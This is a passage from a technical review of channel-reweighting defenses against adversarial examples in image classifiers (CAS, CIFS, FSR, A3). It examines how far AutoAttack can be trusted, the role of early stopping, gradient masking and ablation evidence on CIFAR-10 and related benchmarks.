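The attack probably explains part of the difference. The reduced AutoAttack that Yan and colleagues ran left out FAB and apparently also the targeted version of Auto-PGD, which may be particularly effective against CIFS. Comparing each network's accuracy under PGD-100 and AutoAttack supports this explanation. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, switching from PGD-100 to the reduced AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for the plain network and 2.5 for CIFS. In the 2026 tests, switching to the full version lowered it by 3.2 and 5.8 points. CIFS lost more than the plain network both times, so PGD-100 overstates its robustness relative to the plain network. The retrained module may also have been worse, as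 its low accuracy on clean images suggests.

The remaining gain in the CIFS paper depends on when training stops. At the best checkpoints, the gain almost vanished on ResNet-18, and CIFS did worse than the plain network on WideResNet-28-10. Under PGD-100, the two plain networks lost 4.8 and 7.1 points between their best and last checkpoints, while the CIFS networks lost only 1.1 and 0.5. The plain ResNet-18 peaked around epoch 75, when the learning rate first dropped, and declined from there. Yan and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to compare networks at the end of training because networks overfit. But this comparison isn't fair, because anyone can avoid the decline by saving the network at epoch 75, which requires only some held-out images to choose the checkpoint.

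Overfitting also helps to explain why CIFS brought no gain with TRADES, where it lowered accuracy under PGD-100 by five points. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, a plain network trained with TRADES lost only 0.8 points under AutoAttack between its best and last checkpoints, compared with 4.7 for plain adversarial training, so there was little decline for a module to prevent. But overfitting does not explain why CIFS lowered accuracy so much. When Gonçalves and colleagues tested TRADES networks with and without CIFS, the two were level under PGD-100, at 50.47% and 50.48%, and the one with CIFS was 1.6 points behind under AutoAttack. The size of the five-point loss is probably related to how Yan and colleagues combined the two methods.

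Early stopping would have been a good baseline for the 2026 comparison too. Gonçalves and colleagues do not say which checkpoints they tested. At its best checkpoint, Bai and colleagues' ResNet-18 with no module scored 46.58% under AutoAttack, which is higher than CAS, CIFS, FSR and FTA2C in the first table above and 0.7 points lower than A3. The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice of module, although this comparison is rough because the training code differed.

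### CAS and CIFS in the FACM tests

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, also compared CAS and CIFS with their own defense, which corrects a network's predictions using extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. They tested CAS on a small wide network, WRN-16-4, trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The table compares this network with and without CAS.

| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with CAS |
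|---|---|---|
| None | 80.98 | 80.92 |
| FGSM | 55.80 | 51.36 |
| PGD-20 | 51.83 | 46.92 |
| C&W | 48.54 | 44.44 |
| AutoAttack | 47.2 | 42.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Square Attack, larger limit | 34.4 | 65.2 |
| NAttack | 69.0 | 80.0 |

The figure of 0.48% comes from DeepFool, an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it isn't evidence that the defense collapsed. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest point where the predicted class should change and stops once the network makes a mistake, so every network should score close to zero. Plain TRADES did, as did CIFS with 0.66%, and six other adversarially trained networks scored between 0.4% and 2.1%. The exception is the 33.66% that Yang and colleagues report for their own defense and present as a strength. An attack without a limit can always succeed, so if a third of the images survived, the attack failed to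 find adversarial examples that exist. Their defense selects its correcting classifiers at random on each pass, which would interfere with the gradients.

The AutoAttack result is more informative. CAS lost 4.5 points, more than in any of the 2026 settings. It was behind under every gradient attack in the table but far ahead under both query-based attacks. Its 80% accuracy under NAttack, measured on 200 images, is close to the 79% that Bai and colleagues had reported for CAS with TRADES, so their strange result was not specific to their experiment. This high accuracy does not show robustness, because AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about half of the images that NAttack failed on.

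Square Attack left CAS with 65.2% accuracy, even though Yang and colleagues let it change colour values by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the usual 0.031. It could hardly have done more damage at the usual limit, so AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks must have brought the accuracy down to 42.7%. This is surprising because PGD on the final output had been almost useless against CAS in the attack-weight sweep. Auto-PGD starts with much larger steps, which may carry it past the point where the mask switches to another class.

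The CIFS test is less useful because Yang and colleagues report neither an AutoAttack result for CIFS nor a plain ResNet-18 baseline. CIFS kept 39.8% accuracy under Square Attack and 66.5% under NAttack, so it does not seem to share CAS's resistance to query-based attacks.

### How far AutoAttack can be trusted

AutoAttack has recently overestimated robustness by wide margins on other kinds of defense.

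One kind gives the network a second, "dummy" output for every class. With $K$ classes the network has $2K$ outputs, and training steers attacked images of class $y$ towards output $y+K$. When that output wins, the defense translates it back to $y$, so the final answer is correct. AutoAttack tries to make any other output overtake the true class, while a real success requires a wrong class to overtake both the true class and its dummy:

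$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i > z_y \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i > \max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}).$$

The easiest way to satisfy the condition on the left is to raise the dummy, which does no harm. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, therefore attack both outputs at once, with the loss

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(z, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}.$$

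The weight $\alpha$ shifts the attack towards whichever of the two outputs is higher. On a ResNet-18 with dummy classes, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 32.01% after 100 steps of this attack. A longer version that also targets each wrong class reduced it to 29.52%, far below the roughly 44% that plain adversarial training achieves. (A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42%.) The attack needed only three steps to push accuracy below the AutoAttack figure. It was less effective when Yu and colleagues made $\alpha$ a hard switch between the two outputs, because it could then work against only one at a time.

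AutoAttack optimized the wrong objective here, although the gradients were fine. The channel modules do not change what counts as a wrong answer, so this particular failure should not affect them.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere has more in common with CAS. It feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, attaches a classifier to each of several intermediate layers, and combines their scores by taking the third-highest for each class. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%. They then replaced the third-highest rule with an average, made adversarial examples against that simpler network, and tested them on the original defense, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the random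 noise lowered it to 27.5%, and adding more steps and a margin loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to about 14%.

These tests used only 100 images, but the drop is much too large for the small sample to matter. An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that let perturbations far exceed the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the results after the defense's designer found the error.

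Unlike CAS, CIFS and FSR, that defense relied on randomness and had no adversarial training. A closer parallel comes from Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate. The front end is fully differentiable, contains no randomness and changes the image very little. It also has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow.

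With a classifier adversarially trained at 8/255, the combined network correctly classified 84.8% of 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy only to 82.6%. Square Attack then reduced it to 60.8%, which would be the official AutoAttack result. When Boytsov and colleagues made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and passed them through the front end, accuracy was 43.6%. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated the robustness of a deterministic, differentiable, adversarially trained network by at least 17 points. This means a smooth mask does not rule out gradient masking, although Gonçalves and colleagues offer differentiability as a reason to trust A3.

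Square Attack revealed the front end's gradient masking by succeeding where the gradient attacks had failed. It did not do so on A3, so there is no sign of masking on that scale. Overestimating A3's robustness by two or three points would be much harder to notice, and it would be enough to erase A3's lead. Even a slight overestimate would erase FSR's average lead of 0.2 points.

The results for CAS and CIFS are much less exposed to this problem. Both already trail the plain network, and a better attack could lower their accuracy further but would probably lower the plain network's only a little, as the LAFEAT results for TRADES suggest. Gonçalves and colleagues do not report testing A3 with the attack that exposed the front end, using examples made with the module switched off, though this would take little effort.

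## How much the channel scores contribute

FSR and A3 outperformed the plain network under AutoAttack in most of the 2026 tests, but their channel scores may not be the reason. Both modules also add layers and losses, which can change what the rest of the network learns. Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a defense at a time, give some idea of how much each part contributes.

### FSR without its scores

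Kim and colleagues replaced FSR's Separation Net with simpler rules for choosing which activations to repair. The table gives worst-case accuracy over their four attacks for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Activations repaired | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain adversarial training) | 45.51 | – |
| The lowest ones | 46.42 | 0.91 |
| A random selection | 46.77 | 1.26 |
| All of them | 47.60 | 2.09 |
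| Those with low learned scores | 48.34 | 2.83 |

About three quarters of the gain does not depend on the channel scores. Under AutoAttack, the share is closer to three fifths. The plain network's accuracy was 44.11%, compared with 45.47% for the version that repairs everything without using scores and 46.41% for full FSR.

The version that repairs everything is a good control because it keeps the Recalibration Net and its loss. The scores account for the remaining 0.7 to 0.9 points, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test images, and Kim and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. The scores do seem to carry some information, since they beat random selection by 1.6 points. But this part of the gain is also the least secure, because full FSR has a mask that could mislead an attacker, which the control lacks, and none of the attacks targeted the mask.

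The exact meaning of the scores also matters little for robustness. FSR normally trains the non-robust part of the features to indicate the strongest wrong class. When Kim and colleagues trained it to indicate all classes equally instead, worst-case accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, to 47.90%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 81.46% to 85.16%.

A hard yes-or-no mask gave 46.91%, almost the same as random selection. Its AutoAttack accuracy of 44.26% was barely above the plain network's. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence for the smooth mask. A simpler explanation is that a hard threshold has no gradient, so the Separation Net may have learned very little and produced a nearly arbitrary mask.

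### A3 switched off

Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with A3 and then changed what the module did at test time. All rows except the first show results for that trained network.

| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained without A3 | 85.04 | 49.12 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| A3 switched off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| A3 switched on | 84.37 | 58.66 | 52.33 | 47.28 |
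| Selected channels removed | 85.04 | 51.02 | 51.22 | 46.55 |
| Only selected channels kept | 32.40 | 19.65 | 16.34 | 15.13 |

A3 gains 3.0 points under AutoAttack, and 2.4 of them remain when the module is off. These 2.4 points are also the most trustworthy, because without the module the network is an ordinary ResNet-18 with no mask to interfere with the attack. Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack.

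The way A3 rescales activations may explain this difference. With a nearly on/off mask, A3 multiplies the unselected channels by the factor $\rho$, which depends on the image. The selected channels hardly affect the prediction, so the class scores are roughly $\rho$ times some fixed scores $s_c$. Changing $\rho$ then makes the network more or less confident but does not change which class comes first. It does change the cross-entropy loss, though:

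$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial \rho} = -\Big(s_y - \sum_c p_c\, s_c\Big),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. While the true class $y$ has the highest score, the bracket is positive, so an attack can raise the loss just by lowering $\rho$. PGD may therefore spend part of its limited perturbation on making the network less confident, which never produces an error. An attack on the margin has less of this problem, because the margin is $\rho\,(s_j - s_y)$ for a rival class $j$, and its slope in $\rho$ shrinks to zero as the two scores meet. This fits the C&W results, where switching A3 on adds only 0.7 points. Gonçalves and colleagues also found that the attenuated network was much less confident, at 71% on average for correctly classified clean images, compared with 84% for the plain network.

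The last two rows of the table help show what kind of channels the mask selects. A non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues helps on clean images and hurts under attack, so removing such features should lower clean accuracy and raise accuracy under attack. Removing the channels A3 selected barely changed clean accuracy, which fell by 0.07 points compared with the network with A3 off, and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.17 points instead of rising. The mask therefore seems to select channels that the network can do without, whether or not they are fragile.

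The selected channels are not much more fragile than the others, either. With only the selected channels, the network classified 32.40% of clean images correctly and kept 47% of that accuracy under AutoAttack. With only the remaining channels, it kept 55% of its clean accuracy. This comparison is rough, because the last layer was never trained to work with so few channels.

The network that kept every channel at full strength did almost no better than the one that discarded the selected channels, so discarding them lost little useful information. Gonçalves and colleagues, however, read the result as support for the view that discarding non-robust features does lose such information.

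Most of A3's training benefit may come from its losses. Without the ranking loss, AutoAttack accuracy was 45.41%. Replacing that loss with ordinary cross-entropy on the attenuated, attacked images raised it to 46.73%. With plain adversarial training, this substitute appears to duplicate the main loss, so the comparison with amplified activations adds only about half a point. A3 still reached 47.02% when the module was placed after the first block, where channels respond to simple patterns such as edges. Its position would be expected to matter more if the module worked by identifying channels that mislead the final classification.

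### What the CAS and CIFS ablations leave open

To test the suppression in CAS, Bai and colleagues trained a network with the auxiliary classifier and its loss but did not multiply the channels by their scores. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 44.20%, compared with 46.50% for plain adversarial training and 48.88% for full CAS. They concluded that explicit suppression is essential.

The ablation shows that the extra classifier alone did not help in this setting. But Bai and colleagues measured full CAS with the joint-loss attack, which was too weak. When Yan and colleagues moved their PGD-20 attack from the joint loss with a weight of 2 to the first module alone, the accuracy of CAS fell by 4.5 points, almost as much as the 4.7 points that suppression had supposedly gained. The same correction may not apply in full to the network that Bai and colleagues trained, since their own attack on its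 single module was less damaging. They did not run AutoAttack on the version without suppression, which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

Yan and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that CAS suppresses the intended channels. Even a real gain from the multiplication would not answer this objection. One could check this by recording how often natural images activate each channel and comparing that frequency with the channel's multiplier in the same network.

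Yan and colleagues compared three ways of turning relevance into a mask in CIFS. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 49.87% with the sigmoid, 50.38% with softplus and 51.23% with softmax, compared with 46.64% for the plain network. They took this to confirm that suppressing negatively relevant channels helps and that matching activation to relevance helps further. However, these results are from the end of training, after the plain network had overfitted. At its best checkpoint, the plain network reached 50.64%, which is higher than the sigmoid and softplus results.

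Yan and colleagues' test of module positions is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the scores find a particular set of harmful channels. Under PGD-100, one module after the last block added 1.2 points and one after the second-to-last block added 0.1, but the two together added 4.0. The paper suggests that the features become progressively cleaner. Its ablations do not include a network with trained probes but no mask, or a network with randomly assigned relevances, so they cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the rest of the training procedure. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can explain only intuitively why adjusting channels improves robustness.

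### Reweighting channels without a robustness score

Squeeze-and-excitation (SE), a common component of image networks, provides another control. It averages each channel, passes the averages through a small network and multiplies each channel by the result. The scoring modules work similarly, but SE was designed to improve accuracy on clean images and has no loss of its own that defines which channels are robust.

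Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, found that adding SE to adversarially trained networks made them less robust. They suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too much, so they added a connection that carries the unscaled channels around the module. In a large network, this version raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 59.48% to 60.48% under PGD-20 and from 56.94% to 57.78% under a 40-step C&W attack. The gains on CIFAR-100 were 0.4 and 0.3 points. The CIFAR-10 gains were several times the variation between repeated runs.

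Other tests of SE gave conflicting results. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that the original module clearly improved clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It attributed the difference from the CIFAR-10 result to how much the small network compresses the channel averages, with stronger compression giving less robustness. *EasyRobust* (2025) reported that adding SE to a ResNet-50 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.34 points.

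Generic reweighting can therefore change robust accuracy by about a point in either direction, depending on details unrelated to identifying non-robust channels. FSR's average gain in the 2026 tests and the part of its original gain that depended on scores were both smaller than that. To credit such gains to the scores, a study would need to compare the module with a generic one of similar size.

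### Fixed masks and moving masks

A mask that is the same for every image adds nothing to what a network can compute. If channel $k$ always has the multiplier $m_k$, the last layer's score for class $c$ is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{k,c}\,(m_k a_k) = b_c + \sum_k (w_{k,c}\,m_k)\,a_k.$$

A network with no mask and with the weights $w_{k,c}\,m_k$ gives exactly the same outputs, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples. The multiplier can also go into the layer before the mask. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism*, show this for a convolution with filters $K$ and constant terms $b$:

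$$(x * K + b)\otimes m = x * (K\otimes m) + b\otimes m.$$

Any benefit of a mask must therefore come from its variation between images or from its effect on training.

CAS has only one mask per class, so on CIFAR-10 a module after the last block is equivalent to ten last layers and an auxiliary classifier that picks one of them. A CIFS module in the same place, with a linear probe and the top two classes, is equivalent to 45 last layers, one for each pair of classes. Neither module gives the network new information about the image, because the choice of last layer depends on the same 512 activations that the attacker has already disturbed.

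FSR and A3 have masks that can differ for every image, but the attacker can move these too. For a smooth mask, a small change to the image changes the masked activation by about

$$\Delta(m_k a_k) \approx m_k\,\Delta a_k + a_k\,\Delta m_k.$$

The first term is the damage that would occur if the mask stayed fixed, and the second is the effect of the mask changing. A defender wants the second term to cancel the first, so that the multiplier falls when an attack inflates a channel. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense looks for perturbations where the second term adds to the damage instead. Adversarial training makes the network more resistant to such perturbations, but only those that the training attack finds. If PGD doesn't follow the mask's gradient well, training will include few of the attacks that exploit changes in the mask.

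### A score at one image and the worst case

Robustness depends on the worst perturbation within the limit, but a channel score describes a channel under particular conditions. Activation frequency, which motivated CAS, counts how often a channel activates on the images of one class and on their copies under one attack. The relevance used in CIFS is a gradient, so it measures how strongly a class score would respond to a change in the channel, but not how large a change the attacker can cause. FSR learns its scores from one attacked copy of each image at a time.

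A further difficulty is that one perturbation moves all the channels together. Let $c_k = w_{k,y} - w_{k,j}$ be the contribution of channel $k$ to the lead of the true class $y$ over a rival $j$, per unit of activation. Leaving out the constant terms, the smallest lead that an attacker can reach satisfies

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_k c_k\,a_k(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_k \min_{\delta}\,c_k\,a_k(x+\delta).$$

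The right-hand side adds the worst case for each channel separately. The two sides are equal only if a single perturbation is the worst for every channel.

Combining each channel's separate worst case can make a robust network look easy to fool. In an invented example, two channels have activations of 1.0 and 0.7 on a cat image, and 0.7 and 1.0 on a dog image. The network subtracts the second activation from the first and answers "cat" if the result is positive. Suppose that any attack shifts both activations by the same amount, up to 0.5 in either direction. The difference then stays at 0.3 for the cat image and −0.3 for the dog image, so no attack succeeds. But for the cat image, combining the lowest possible first activation with the highest possible second one gives 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which wrongly implies that an attack could change the answer.

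Removing the second channel makes the cat image easier to misclassify, because that channel cancels out the attack's effect on the first one. It still looks like an ideal candidate for suppression, since it counts against the true class and an attack can raise it from 0.7 to 1.2. Without it, the network has to compare the first channel with a fixed threshold, say 0.85, and an attack that lowers the first channel by just over 0.15 changes the prediction from cat to dog. Real channels do not move together so perfectly, but any score computed for one channel at a time will miss effects of this kind.

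The results for CAS suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Bai and colleagues showed that CAS brought the activation frequencies of natural and attacked images closer together, and argued that a network is more robust when these frequencies are closer. Yet CAS was less accurate than the plain network in nearly all the later tests. The frequencies may be a poor measure of robustness, or PGD-20 may not have found the perturbations that most damage CAS, in which case the plots don't show the activation frequencies under the most damaging attack.

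### Masks as an aid to training

Proponents of these modules can reply that a score need not measure robustness to be useful, as long as it helps training. A mask changes which weights receive large gradients during training, and it can discourage the network from spreading its evidence over many weak channels.

There is good evidence that masks can improve accuracy on clean images through their effect on training. Huang and colleagues found that in trained networks, SE and similar modules gave each channel almost the same multiplier for every image. They then trained networks with multipliers that did not depend on the image, and merged them into the other weights afterwards. The final network had the same structure, size and speed as one that never had a mask, but its accuracy was higher. It rose from 76.13% to 76.70% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and from 92.97% to 94.47% for a 164-layer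 ResNet on CIFAR-10. Since the mask was gone by test time, the benefit must have come from training. These networks were not adversarially trained, so the experiment doesn't show that robustness would also improve.

CAS has a similar effect without any attacks. Bai and colleagues found that it raised the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 92.75% to 94.56%, and they described CAS as a generic training strategy. Suppressing an attack's effects cannot explain this improvement, because neither training nor testing involved an attack.

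A3 provides the best evidence of a gain in robustness itself, since most of its AutoAttack gain remained with the module off. If this holds for other networks, it would make sense to train with the module and then remove it. In the published test, turning it off lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about half a point but raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points, and removing it would leave the attacker no mask to manipulate. Used this way, A3 would work only through training, so it should be compared with early stopping and other ways to reduce overfitting, which need no channel scores.

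### Discarding or recalibrating

Researchers also disagree about what to do with features that a defense identifies as non-robust. Kim and colleagues argue for repairing them, because discarding them loses evidence about the true class. In their own AutoAttack comparison, plain adversarial training kept 44.11% accuracy. Three defenses that they classify as discarding features did about as well, with 44.57% for Feature Denoising, 44.23% for CAS and 43.94% for CIFS. FSR, which repairs features, kept 46.41%. But these defenses also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of repair.

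Kim and colleagues' ablations are more useful. A version of FSR trained to pass on only the robust part kept 44.96% accuracy, 1.45 points less than the full version. That gap overstates the value of repairing activations at test time, because the smaller version was also trained without the Recalibration Net and its loss. When the fully trained network passed on only the robust part, accuracy was 45.82%. So the repaired activations added about 0.6 points at test time, and even this comparison favors repair, because the last layer had been trained to receive them. The remaining 0.9 points appear to come from training with the Recalibration Net.

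Kim and colleagues are probably right that the non-robust part contains useful evidence. They classified the features of attacked images by their five nearest neighbors among the features of natural images. This gave the correct class for 54.69% of attacked images with the unrepaired non-robust part alone, 66.21% with the robust part, and 70.91% with the full repaired features. However, the repair network gets no information beyond the activations it receives. It can make the evidence in them easier for the last layer to use, but so could any other layer, which may be why repairing everything worked nearly as well.

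*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) applies the same argument to fine detail in the features. Attacks mainly disturb this detail, and some earlier defenses filter it out. To keep whatever helps the prediction, the method instead passes the detail through a three-layer repair network and adds it back to the coarser features.

By contrast, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) found that discarding can work without a learned score. The method takes networks that are already adversarially trained and removes small variations of the features around their mean, on the theory that these variations matter little to the prediction but help the attacker. AutoAttack accuracy of the leading networks rose from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. This removal makes a network's response flat in places, which can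 leave a gradient attack without a direction to follow, so the gains also need testing with an attack that replaces the flat step on the backward pass.
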